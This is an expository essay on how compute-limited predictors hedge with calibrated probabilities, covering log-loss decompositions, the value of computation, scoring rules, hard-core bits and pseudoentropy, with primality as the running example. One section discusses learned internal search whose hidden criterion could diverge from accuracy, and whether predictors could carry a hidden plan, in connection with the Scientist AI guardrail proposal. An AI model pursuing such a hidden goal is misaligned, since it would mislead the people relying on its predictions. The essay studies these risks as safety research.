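# Calibrated hedging by predictors with limited computation, and whether it can replace computing harder

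## A question with a fixed answer that is too costly to compute

Calibrated hedging means answering a question with a probability instead of working out the answer, so that, for example, claims given a 70% probability turn out true about 70% of the time. It matters most for questions that have a definite answer but take too much computation to answer. One example is whether a particular 40-digit number is prime. The number either has a divisor other than 1 and itself or it doesn't, and no future event or experiment affects which. A laptop running a modern primality test can settle the question in a fraction of a second, but suppose a predictor has to reply before it can run any test.

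The predictor can still estimate the probability that a number is prime. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the numbers near a large number N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 40-digit numbers, that is about 1 in 92. So if someone picks a 40-digit number at random, "1 in 92" is a sensible reply, even though whether that number is prime is already fixed. Out of a million such numbers, just under 11,000 will be prime, which matches the reply. Answering "not prime" every time would be right about 99 times in 100, but it would express a certainty for which the predictor has no grounds, and it would be wrong about every prime.

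A hedged answer is a spread-out probability of this kind, given in place of an answer that the predictor has not worked out. Most of the terms for judging whether a hedged answer is good come from weather forecasting.

Log loss penalizes a forecast by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Yoshua Bengio's AI safety non-profit LawZero, gives the example of a system that receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05. If the day is dry, the penalty is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If it rains, the penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 5% and reports 5% expects a penalty of 0.20. Reporting 20% raises that to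 0.29, and reporting 1% raises it to 0.24.

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 30% of the days when it announces a 30% chance of rain. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. This forecaster lacks sharpness, which measures how far calibrated probabilities move from the base rate towards 0 or 1. A forecaster who announces 90% on some days and 5% on others is sharper, provided it rains on 90% and 5% of those days respectively. A bounded predictor has a fixed limit on time, depth or size for each query. One example is a neural network that passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, since it does the same amount of computation for a trivial question as for a very hard one.

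### Chance, missing data and missing computation

Machine-learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as with the next roll of a fair die, while epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, as with whether a die is loaded, which could be settled by throwing it enough times. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) separates the two by whether more information could reduce the uncertainty. The most-cited definition in deep learning, from Kendall and Gal in 2017, describes epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data would explain away.

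The prime fits neither description. Chance plays no part in it, and the predictor already has all the information it needs, namely the digits and the rules of arithmetic, but lacks the computation to find the answer. Uncertainty that more computation would remove, without more data, is computational uncertainty. It is usually called logical uncertainty when the statement follows from known axioms or code, as it does here.

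Real questions tend to mix all three. Whether a new drug molecule will bind to a protein in a given test tube depends partly on thermal noise, partly on unmeasured details of the protein, and partly on known equations of quantum physics that nobody can solve exactly for a system of that size.

The 2019 survey also concludes that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not absolute notions, since changing the setting of a learning problem can turn one into the other. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) extends this point with a small example. A hidden quantity J has two equally likely values, and the training data carry no information about it at any sample size, but one observation from a region the training data never cover reveals it. The paper concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and what one may acquire to reduce it.

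That paper distinguishes chance, uncertainty that more samples remove, and uncertainty that only a different source of data removes. It does not list processor time as something one might acquire, but the argument extends easily to it. A few million more steps of arithmetic would remove the uncertainty about the prime, while new measurements of the world would not, unless someone else had done the arithmetic and published the result. The timing of the extra computation also matters. A developer can do it once, during training, or again on every query, and the dispute over hedging is largely about questions for which extra computation during training is not enough.

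### The Scientist AI proposal

Hedging became a practical design question with Scientist AI, a plan for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. In *AI Scientists*, a blog post that preceded the formal proposal, Bengio described an ideal scientist that would list every theory compatible with the observations, weight each by its simplicity and its fit to the data, and answer any question by averaging over the theories. The weights form a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities reached by starting from a set of initial probabilities (a prior) and updating them on the data. Nobody can do this calculation exactly at any interesting scale, but Bengio bet that large neural networks could learn to approximate it.

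Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, turned the bet into a research plan and explained why exact answers can take so much computation. It may be easy to compute the probability that the grass is wet given that it is raining. Computing the probability of rain given wet grass requires a sum over every other way the grass could have become wet, including sprinklers that the question never mentions. With n unstated yes-or-no variables, the sum can run to 2^n terms, which is about 10^30 for a hundred variables. The plan therefore calls for amortized inference, in which developers use a lot of computation to train a network once, and the network then answers each query in a single fast pass. Go is also much easier to specify than to solve. Its rules fit on a page of code, but perfect play is computationally infeasible, so strong programs use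 large networks to approximate it.

An amortized network makes errors that no further observation of the world would correct. Bengio and colleagues proposed the term "computational uncertainty" for these, because more computation reduces it, rather than more data. They had a safety application in mind. If a network's estimate of the probability that an action is harmful has a wide margin of error, whoever relies on it should apply a stricter threshold. They conceded that this category overlaps with uncertainty that more data reduces, because training on more synthetic examples, which the system generates from its own model of the world, also shrinks computational uncertainty. The overlap seems to me only verbal, since synthetic examples give no new information about the world and are just one way of using computation.

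The later papers rename the parts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the Predictor is a network that estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true, given a context. The Explainer proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns probabilities to them, and the system averages over several such sets to get a better estimate than a single pass would give. Before an answer is released, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the probability of a harm the designers have specified, and it withholds the answer if the increase passes a threshold. In LawZero's example, the Predictor gives a recipe for a deadly toxin a 55% chance of working, the guardrail puts the chance of harm from releasing that figure at 30%, and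 the user gets no prediction. Much of this remains a plan. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) described the work as under way, and the July 2026 paper is a theoretical argument with no trained system behind it.

That paper also ties hedging to computation more precisely than its predecessor did. Write Q for the Predictor's probability and P for the exact posterior. For a deductive consequence of what the system already has, such as the primality of a given number, P is 0 or 1. Bengio and colleagues note that working out which can take a lot of computation, so they do not assume that Q reaches the right value. For rain in Montreal, P may itself be 0.05, so some of the spread in Q correctly reflects uncertainty about the weather. To separate this uncertainty from the kind caused by missing computation, they consider statements about the posterior, such as "P for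 rain is below 0.1", which are either true or false given the prior and the data. If Q gives such a statement a probability of 0.8, all of the remaining doubt comes from missing computation. In this sense, they say that the entropy of Q, a measure of spread that is zero at 0 or 1 and largest at one half, reflects insufficient compute.

This reading holds only if the Predictor is well calibrated. A network that returns 0.99 after doing no useful work has low entropy even though a great deal of computation is missing. The paper proves that its safeguard against this, called epistemic caution, works only in the limit of growing training compute. It leaves measuring computational uncertainty at finite budgets to future work.

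### Why some fear the computation itself

Amortized inference works well when what a network learns from some queries helps it answer many others. This rarely happens with primality, because there are 9 × 10^39 numbers with 40 digits, far too many for a network to store, and apart from quick checks for small divisors, knowing whether one number is prime barely helps predict whether another is. To do much better than the base rate of 1 in 92, a predictor has to run computations on the number it is given.

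Training on log loss favours whatever lowers the penalty, so a large enough network might learn internal search, a procedure that generates candidate answers to the query, tests them and keeps the best. For primes this is probably harmless, since a routine that tries divisors ranks them by whether they divide the number. The concern is a more general search, which training could reuse across chemistry, software and politics, and which would rank candidates by a criterion that no developer wrote down. That criterion might agree with accuracy throughout training and diverge from it later. Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known statement of this concern in 2019, under the name of learned optimization, and Bengio and colleagues discuss it as an objection to their own design.

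Their reply doesn't require ruling out search. They argue that a Predictor that enabled a serious harm would have to underestimate that harm in a coordinated way over many queries, and that few networks at any given level of loss would do so. Their theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor by the largest share of dangerous networks at any loss level before training, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They expect this factor to be small because the training signal never depends on what happens after an answer is released. But they allow that it could grow if dangerous networks happen to be more capable or fit the data better, and internal search is an obvious possible cause of such a correlation. If low loss on hard questions favours networks that search, and those networks are more often dangerous, training would raise the dangerous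 share without any signal about consequences.

The 2025 proposal contains a different argument, that a network under constant pressure to predict well with limited computation has none to spare for a hidden plan, because any computation used for the plan makes some prediction worse. This argument has some force against scheming that doesn't improve predictions, but much less against search in general, because search can improve predictions enough to justify the computation it uses.

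Counting a calibrated "1 in 92" as a good reply might be a simpler defence, since a network could then do well without searching, but it may not remove the pressure to build search. Log loss is zero for a correct and certain answer and positive for a hedged one, so further computation can still lower the loss. The 2025 proposal also presents it as a strength that more computation always brings the network closer to the exact posterior, which for a prime means closer to 0 or 1.

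Even if the pressure to develop internal search did disappear, the people who use the system would be worse off. Suppose a guardrail must judge whether a program will do damage, and the only way to find out is to trace the program's execution. Without the trace, the guardrail can return the base rate for programs of that sort, say 2%. A threshold of 1% then blocks all of them, and a threshold of 5% lets all of them through. The question is whether accepting hedged answers removes the incentive to develop internal search, or leaves it in place and only makes the answers less useful.

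## What log loss rewards: calibration, information and the price of computing

The average log loss of any predictor is exactly the sum of two amounts, and hedging can reduce only one of them to zero.

Suppose we group a predictor's yes-or-no questions by the probability it assigned, and only 70% of the statements in the 90% group are true. Base-2 logarithms give penalties in bits, and one unit of the natural-log penalty used so far equals 1.44 bits. The penalty for assigning 90% is 0.15 bits when the statement is true and 3.32 bits when it is false, so the average for this group is about 1.10 bits per question. Assigning 50% every time would have been better, because the penalty is then always exactly 1 bit. Assigning 70% would have given an average of 0.88 bits, the lowest possible with a single probability for the whole group.

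Those 0.88 bits are the entropy of a 70% chance, H(0.7). The other 0.22 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true frequency and the stated one, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Write S for the stated probability and Y for the true answer. Averaging over all the piles gives:

log loss = H(Y|S) + the average divergence between the true frequency given S and S itself

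H(Y|S) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the predictor's forecast is known. The second term is miscalibration. This kind of split was already well known for the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to all strictly proper scoring rules with finitely many outcomes.

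Hedging removes the second term and requires no insight into the questions. A developer can do it from outside with a lookup table that turns every 90% into 70%. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove that such a table can reduce no other part of the loss, since it never separates two questions that received the same forecast. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that once a predictor is calibrated, no relabelling of its answers lowers its expected loss under any proper rule. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) restate this theorem in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*. To improve further, the predictor has to distinguish between questions that it has been giving the same forecast.

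Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also split the first term. If X is everything in the question as posed, then H(Y|S) = I(Y;X|S) + H(Y|X). The conditional mutual information I(Y;X|S) is the information about the answer that X contains and the forecast leaves out, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that would remain after extracting all the information in X. Both are positive for rain in Montreal. For the 40-digit number, H(Y|X) is zero because the digits determine the answer, so a calibrated predictor's whole loss is information in the question that it didn't extract. The loss alone isn't enough to tell which case applies. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, make this point about squared loss, which can be large because nature is random or because it is deterministic but too complex for the predictors under consideration.

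### What one more computation is worth

If the predictor works out a further fact Z from the question before it answers, the lowest loss it can reach falls by I(Y;Z|S), from H(Y|S) to H(Y|S,Z).

This amount is never negative. Knowing Z divides each pile into smaller piles, whose true frequencies average out to the old one. The entropy curve bends downwards everywhere, so the average entropy of the smaller piles can't exceed the entropy of the original pile, and the two are equal only if the smaller piles all have the original frequency. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example in which X is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the statement is true 90% of the time when X is 1 and 10% of the time when X is 2. A predictor that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and has an average log loss of 1 bit per question, while one that says 90% or 10% depending on X averages 0.47 bits.

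Under log loss, a calibrated predictor has no added penalty for miscalibration, but it can still lower its expected loss by learning more about the outcome, until there is nothing left to learn.

A predictor asked for the probability that a random number near 10^40 is prime can lower its expected log loss with a few divisions. The base rate of primes there is 1 in 92.1, or 1.09%, so a predictor that always answers 1.09% has an expected loss of H(0.0109), about 0.086 bits a question. Another predictor first divides the number by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Only 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 of all numbers, about 23%, are divisible by none of these, but they include every prime of this size, so 4.75% of them are prime. The predictor can answer 4.75% for these numbers, with an average loss of 0.28 bits each, and 0 for the rest, with no loss. Its average loss over all numbers is 0.063 bits.

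| What the predictor does | What it answers | Log loss (bits per number) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.09% | 0.086 |
| Divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 0 or 4.75% | 0.063 |
| Divides by the 25 primes below 100 | 0 or 9.0% | 0.053 |
| Divides by the 78,498 primes below a million | 0 or 26.7% | 0.034 |
| Runs a modern primality test | 0 or 1, almost surely right | about 0 |

Every row describes a calibrated predictor, so a calibration check would not distinguish the five. Trial division has steeply diminishing returns. The first four divisions reduce log loss by 0.023 bits and the next 78,494 by only 0.029, whereas a primality test settles whether the number is prime with roughly 133 squarings, one for each binary digit. How much a given amount of computation reduces log loss therefore depends heavily on the algorithm.

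In Shannon's information theory, dividing a number by 3 can't produce information about it, because the digits already determine the answer, and processing a message never adds to what it reveals about something else. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) instead measures information relative to a family of predictors. The usable information X holds about Y is the amount by which seeing X lowers the best log loss the family can achieve in predicting Y. An encrypted message may carry a lot of Shannon information about an enemy's plans but no usable information for predictors that can't break the cipher, and decrypting it creates usable information. By this measure, a 40-digit number holds about 0.014 bits about its own primality for predictors that read only the last digit. Appending the result of a primality test as a new last digit, 1 for prime and 0 for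 not, lets the same predictors get the full 0.086 bits of Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that a feature computed from the input creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

### Why a small edge earns so little

Partial clues about primality take little computation to find, but on many other questions a feasible computation gives only a slight lean towards one answer. If two answers start out equally likely, and a predictor can be right with probability 1/2 + e and honestly reports that probability, its expected loss is H(1/2 + e). For small e this is close to 1 − 2.9e² bits, with no term in e itself because the entropy curve is flat at its peak. A 1% edge (51% right) lowers the loss by about 0.0003 bits, and a 10% edge lowers it by 0.029, a hundred times as much. With a 1% edge, it takes about 10,000 questions for the improvement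 to equal the random scatter in the average loss. Hard-core bits, which are studied in cryptography, are a more extreme case because, given standard assumptions, no fast predictor has more than a negligible edge on them.

Hedging at 50% loses almost nothing in this calculation, which assumes that the predictor's edge is spread evenly across questions. One predictor might be 51% sure of its answer to every question, while another settles 2% of the questions outright and says 50% on the rest. Both are right 51% of the time when forced to choose, but compared with always saying 50%, the second saves 0.02 bits per question, about 70 times as much as the first.

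Internal search is likely to resemble the second predictor. A procedure that proposes and checks factors, proofs or passwords either finds a correct one, which settles the question, or fails, which provides fairly little information. The flatness of the entropy curve reduces the reward for weak hunches much more than the reward for a search that occasionally succeeds.

### Putting a price on computing

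Everything so far treats computation as free, and under that assumption hedging is never the best policy on a question with a definite answer that some available computation would reveal. To make it one, charge the predictor λ bits for each step of computation, so that it tries to minimize its log loss plus λ times the number of steps. Working out Z, which takes t steps, then pays if

I(Y;Z|S) > λt

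and otherwise the predictor should leave Z alone and report its calibrated probability. This is the log-loss version of an old idea. In 1968 James Matheson and I. J. Good separately proposed choosing computations by how much they could be expected to improve a decision, with Good thinking of chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed this into the "value of computation". *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing, with deliberation ending when no computation has a positive value.

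Suppose we apply the rule to the primes with a penalty of 0.005 bits per division. If the predictor does the same divisions on every number, dividing by 2 saves 0.011 bits on average, dividing by 3 saves 0.0064 and dividing by 5 saves 0.0036. It should therefore divide only by 2 and 3, then answer 0 if either divides the number and 3.3% otherwise. If the predictor can stop as soon as it finds a divisor, it does the later divisions only on the remaining numbers, which lowers their average penalty. It should then continue up to 17, which still takes fewer than three divisions per number on average. Some networks learn when to stop, a technique known as learned halting.

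However, a predictor that decides one step at a time whether to keep computing can stop too early. Suppose each step adds a penalty of 0.001 bits. A predictor that continues only while the next division should reduce its loss by more than the penalty will try the first 34 primes, up to 139, and then stop with a loss of 0.051 bits. About 11% of numbers are still undecided at that point, with an uncertainty of 0.46 bits each. For each of these, 133 squarings would settle the answer for a total penalty of 0.13 bits, but the predictor never starts the test because the squarings give no information until the last one.

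Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove the general version in *Selecting Computations*. They call the one-step rule myopic and show that whenever it recommends computing, the optimal policy computes too. The optimal policy can also compute when the rule recommends stopping, because changing one's mind often takes several computations. They also prove that the optimal policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per computation. For a calibrated predictor under log loss, perfect information is worth H(Y|S). With a penalty of 0.001 bits a step, the bound for a number near 10^40 is an average of 86 steps. Running the full test on every number would exceed this, but dividing by 34 primes first and testing only the survivors takes about 21 steps on average.

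Whether computing is worthwhile depends on the units of the gain as well as the resources used. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, consider a person who wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and can take $1 for passing. They suggest that many people would pass on all but simple inputs. Passing would be a mistake for a randomly drawn 40-digit number, since saying "not prime" without any computation wins $978 on average, and a primality test would add only $22. Passing makes more sense if somebody picked the number to be difficult, because the base rate then no longer applies.

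Halpern and Pass also show that a hint can be valuable without changing any probability that bears on the decision. Suppose a secret number lies in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits gives no information about the secret, but it cuts the number of combinations to try from 2^40 to 2^20. In the break-even rule, the information to be gained stays the same and t becomes about a million times smaller. A question that a predictor is right to hedge on today may therefore become worth computing once somebody discovers a shortcut.

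A hard limit on computation can take the place of a price. A predictor with a fixed limit must give up one computation to do another, so the effective price of a step is the reduction in log loss that the best alternative use of that step would have given. Bengio and colleagues rely on this kind of competition when they argue that a network under pressure to predict well has no computation to spare for a hidden plan. As the limit rises, the effective price falls, and computing becomes optimal on more of the questions where hedging used to be. With no price and no limit, the optimal prediction on a question with a definite answer is that answer.

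In a network with a fixed stack of layers, a primality circuit takes up room whether or not the current question concerns primes, so its gain counts only in proportion to how often such questions arise. If one question in a million asks whether a 40-digit number is prime, a perfect primality test lowers the average loss by less than a ten-millionth of a bit compared with calibrated hedging. The network then does better to hedge on primes and use the room for something more common. A general search procedure adds up its gains over every kind of question it helps with, so it could be worth the room even where no specialized circuit would be.

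### Scoring rules as incentives for effort

A developer might hope to weaken the incentive to compute by training on a different proper scoring rule. Economists have studied the opposite problem of how to pay forecasters so that they do research. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an investor who pays an analyst to forecast whether a project will succeed. Under a version of the Brier score that pays at most 100, an analyst who knows nothing can report 50% and collect 75 for certain. If research would bring the analyst's belief to either 75% or 25%, the expected payment would rise to 81.25. The research is worth 6.25 to an analyst who cares only about the average payment. If it costs more, the analyst reports 50%, which is honest and calibrated but gives the investor no new information.

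Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, asked which proper scoring rule gets the most effort from a forecaster. The forecaster predicts the next toss of a coin whose bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and can first toss the coin any number of times at a cost of c per toss. After n tosses with k heads, the right forecast is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Under any strictly proper rule, one more toss raises the expected score, so only the cost makes the forecaster stop.

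After n tosses, the next one adds roughly p(1 − p)G″(p)/2n² to the expected score, where p is the coin's bias, G(p) is the expected score of someone who believes p and reports it, and G″ measures how sharply G curves. The forecaster stops when this gain drops below c, the score deducted for each toss, which happens after about √(p(1 − p)G″(p)/2c) tosses. With log loss, p(1 − p)G″(p) is the same for every p, so the forecaster makes about the same number of tosses whatever the coin's bias. That number is about 85 when c is 0.0001 bits, and making c a hundred times smaller raises it only tenfold, to about 850. Under the Brier score, G″ is constant, so the forecaster tosses most when the coin is close to fair and less as it becomes more lopsided.

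For a fair comparison, Neyman and colleagues rescale every rule so that a forecaster who knows the bias exactly scores 1 on average and one who never tosses scores 0. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's doctoral thesis, reports that when each toss costs little, the forecaster's average error is about 3% larger under log loss than under the best possible rule, and about 10% larger under the Brier score. The Brier score does better than log loss on measures that weigh large errors very heavily, such as the average sixteenth power of the error. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, capped the expected payment and found that, among smooth rules, log scoring is best for learning about a coin by tossing it, while the quadratic rule, which is the Brier score in another form, is best for a broad class of estimates from large samples.

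Coin tosses are samples, and it isn't obvious that these results carry over to computation. They clearly do for weather simulations. The thesis compares a toss to one run of a simulation, which takes time, energy or computing power. Forecasters typically make between 5 and 100 runs from slightly different starting conditions and calculate the share in which it rains, so each run adds a little evidence, as a toss does. A primality test delivers its evidence all at once, and this changes how the two scoring rules compare. The four small divisions achieve 27% of the total possible saving under log loss but only 4% under the Brier score, because the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 5%. Under the Brier score, a predictor can still earn the other 96% by running the full test. Replacing log loss with the Brier score would therefore weaken the incentive for quick screening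 and strengthen, in relative terms, the incentive to settle the question completely.

Some scoring rules reward a slight edge far more than log loss does. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Hartline, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that when payments must stay within fixed bounds and the forecaster decides once whether to make an effort, the best rule for a yes-or-no event amounts to a bet on one side or the other. If both answers are equally likely at the start, an edge of one percentage point earns 2% of the largest possible gain under this bet, against 0.03% under log loss. But the bet gives the same score to a forecast of 51% as to one of 99%, so the forecaster has no reason to report a calibrated probability. Anyone who wants calibrated probabilities needs a strictly proper rule, and under every such rule a computation that bears on the answer raises the expected score if computing isn't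 penalized.

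## Questions on which no fast predictor can beat a spread-out answer

A primality test on a 40-digit number needs only about 133 squarings, so hedging on whether the number is prime makes sense only for a predictor with a very tight limit on computation. Cryptographers want questions whose answers are fixed but can't be found by any computer an attacker could build. On such a question, a fast predictor can barely improve its prediction by computing, and an answer of 50% is as good as it can give.

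### A bit that looks like a coin flip

Such questions can be built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to undo. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes, since nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Here, an algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any such power as the input gets longer. A function f is one-way if a fast algorithm can compute it, but every fast algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x).

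A one-way function can hide x as a whole without hiding every fact about it, since it may scramble half the digits of x and copy the rest unchanged. A hard-core bit is a yes-or-no fact that is easy to compute from x but that no fast algorithm can guess noticeably better than 50-50 from f(x). *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions* (Goldreich and Levin, 1989) gives a fact that stays hidden whichever one-way function is used. Let x be a random string of binary digits, and publish f(x) together with a second random string r of the same length. The hidden fact is whether the digits of x in the positions where r has a 1 add up to an odd number. If x is 1011 and r is 1101, those digits are 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2, so the answer is no.

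The proof turns any good guesser into a method for recovering x. If the guesser were always right, setting r to 1000...0 would reveal the first digit of x, 0100...0 would reveal the second, and so on. A guesser that is right 51% of the time might be wrong on all of those values of r, so the method uses its guesses on many random values instead. It builds candidates for x one digit at a time and drops any beginning that agrees too poorly with the guesses. Few candidates remain, because one set of guesses can't agree well with many different strings. At 51%, at most 2,500 strings can fit that well, and a fast algorithm can apply f to each to see which gives the published value. So if f is one-way, the guesser can't exist.

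*Notes for Lecture 14* (Trevisan, 2002) proves the case in which f never sends two strings to the same output. In that case f(x) and r determine the bit completely, so a predictor with unlimited time would have a log loss of zero. But no fast predictor can get its log loss more than a negligible amount below 1 bit, which is the loss from answering 50% every time. Suppose a fast predictor had an average log loss d bits below 1. A short calculation shows that guessing "yes" with the probability it states would be right with probability at least 1/2 + 0.35d. Even if d were only 0.01, the guesses would be right at least 50.35% of the time, which the theorem rules out for long enough strings.

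This also excludes a predictor that settles 2% of the questions and says 50% on the rest, because it would be right 51% of the time. Searching for x helps only slightly, since trying one candidate settles the bit with probability 1 in 2^n, where n is the length of x. If x has 256 binary digits, each attempt lowers the expected log loss by about 10^-77 bits. A network therefore gains essentially nothing in log loss from internal search on such a question, or from any other computation within its limits.

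### Entropy that only slow observers can remove

Most difficult questions leave a fast predictor something to find, as the small divisors did for primes. Vadhan and Zheng (2011), in *Characterizing Pseudoentropy and Simplifying Pseudorandom Generator Constructions*, give the general rule for how much. Write X for the question and B for its answer. The answer has pseudoentropy of at least k given X if there is another variable C such that

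- the entropy of C given X is at least k, and
- no fast algorithm can tell the pair (X, B) from the pair (X, C) with more than a negligible advantage.

For a hard-core bit, C is a fair coin flip. The real bit has no entropy once the question is known, but to a fast observer it appears to have one full bit of entropy.

Vadhan and Zheng prove that B has pseudoentropy of at least H(B|X) + δ exactly when no fast algorithm can produce answers whose distribution is within δ of the true one, in KL divergence. A predictor's log loss is H(B|X) plus the KL divergence between the true distribution and its forecasts. The lowest log loss that fast predictors can approach is therefore the pseudoentropy of the answer. Some simple cases, in bits per question:

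| Yes-or-no question | True entropy | Best log loss for a fast predictor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin flip unrelated to the input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A hard-core bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A hard-core bit, reversed at random 10% of the time | 0.47 | 1 | 0.53 |
| An easy question half the time, otherwise a hard-core bit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gap is the part of the loss due to missing computation. It is zero for the coin flip, because a fast algorithm can match a fair coin's distribution exactly by flipping its own coin, even though it can't predict the outcome. In the third row, 50% is the right answer for a fast predictor, while one with unlimited computation would give 10% or 90%.

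One direction of the theorem is easy to prove by using log loss as a test. If fast algorithms can't distinguish B from C, a fast predictor must have about the same loss on both, since otherwise comparing the losses would distinguish them. (The proof needs the predictor to keep its probabilities slightly away from 0, so that no single outcome produces a very large loss.) No predictor, however slow, can have a loss on C below the entropy of C. A fast predictor therefore can't do much better than that on B, even if the entropy of B is zero.

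The other direction says that if every fast predictor falls short by at least δ, then some variable has δ more entropy than the real answer B, yet no fast test can tell the two apart. Suppose instead that for every candidate C with that much entropy, some fast test separates it from B. The min-max theorem then combines these tests into a single test D that works against all the candidates. Vadhan and Zheng turn D into a predictor. For a question x, it gives each possible answer a a probability proportional to 2^(kD(x,a)), so answers that D accepts as real get more weight. They choose k so that the forecast has exactly δ more entropy than the truth. The KL divergence is then δ minus k times the test's advantage, so this predictor falls short by less than δ, contradicting the assumption. So when a fast predictor hedges more than it needs to, a fast test can detect this, and the test can be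 used to sharpen the forecast.

The theorem requires the number of possible answers to be small. Suppose the question is f(x), where f is one-way and never repeats an output, and the answer is the whole string x. No fast algorithm can produce x, but the pseudoentropy is negligible, because anyone can check a proposed answer by applying f to it. A predictor that only assigns probabilities to statements such as "the password is 7Kq2" may therefore have no reason to hedge, even if it could only guess when asked to produce the password itself.

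Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, show that for answers from a small set, a single fast predictor comes close to the best feasible result under log loss, the Brier score and accuracy at once. Its forecasts also form the highest-entropy distribution that fast tests can't tell from the truth, up to some differences in the sizes of the tests and the predictor. Replacing log loss with another common rule changes how much each extra computation improves the score, as with the four small divisions, but the correct hedged answer stays the same once no feasible computation is left.

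### Long texts

A language model answers many questions in a row, since it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it, and its losses add up. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one that fast algorithms can't tell from coin flips. Suppose a document consists of 10,000 binary digits of a generator's output, followed by the 256-digit seed that produced them. The document contains only 256 bits of randomness, but a fast model that reads from left to right loses about 1 bit on each of the 10,000 digits. If the seed came first, the model could lose 256 bits on the seed, then run the generator and lose nothing on the rest.

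Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, prove that if one-way functions exist, some easily produced data leaves every efficient next-token model with an excess loss proportional to the length of the text. A compression program can compress the same data perfectly because it sees the whole document before it starts. In the example above, it can store the seed and discard the rest. Better training wouldn't close the gap. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, point out that the limit applies even to a model whose designer knows the exact distribution of the data and sets every part of the model by hand. Whether training finds a good fast predictor when one exists is a separate question.

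### Forecasts that no test can refute

Pseudoentropy measures the unavoidable loss but does little to explain what an individual forecast means. A patient's chance of surviving five years concerns a single event, and there may be no group of identical patients whose outcomes could be counted. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) judge a predictor by whether tests can tell real outcomes from simulated ones, which are drawn for each case using the predictor's probability. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, for a given set of tests and a margin ε, if every test in the set accepts the real and simulated outcomes at rates that differ by at most ε.

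Their main illustration resembles a hard-core bit. Nature fixes in advance which half of all individuals will have the outcome, but no efficient observer can tell who is in that half. Giving everybody a probability of 1/2 is then, in their words, "the best computationally feasible understanding of Nature". An observer with limited computing power could not distinguish this case from one in which Nature tosses a fair coin for each individual.

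Whether a hedged answer passes depends heavily on the set of tests, as the 40-digit numbers show. A predictor that always answers 1 in 92 is calibrated, but it fails a test that looks for multiples of 3 labeled "prime", which make up about 0.36% of its simulated data and never appear in real data. A predictor that first divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 passes this test. It fails one that runs a full primality check and looks for composite numbers labeled "prime", which make up about 1% of its simulated data. An observer who can compute more than the predictor can therefore find fault with a hedged answer that other observers cannot fault. Gopalan and Hu treat ordinary calibration as the weakest version of the idea, with tests that use only the forecast and the outcome, not the question.

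Dwork and colleagues define four levels according to what the tests may see, and illustrate them with a medical board that audits survival predictions:

1. The board sees only patients' files and outcomes.
2. It also sees the forecast for each of those patients.
3. It can also ask for forecasts for any other patient, real or invented.
4. It can read the program's code.

Passing at the second level is roughly equivalent to multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many subgroups as well as overall. When the task is to predict whether a number is prime, the subgroups might include the multiples of 3 and the numbers that end in 7.

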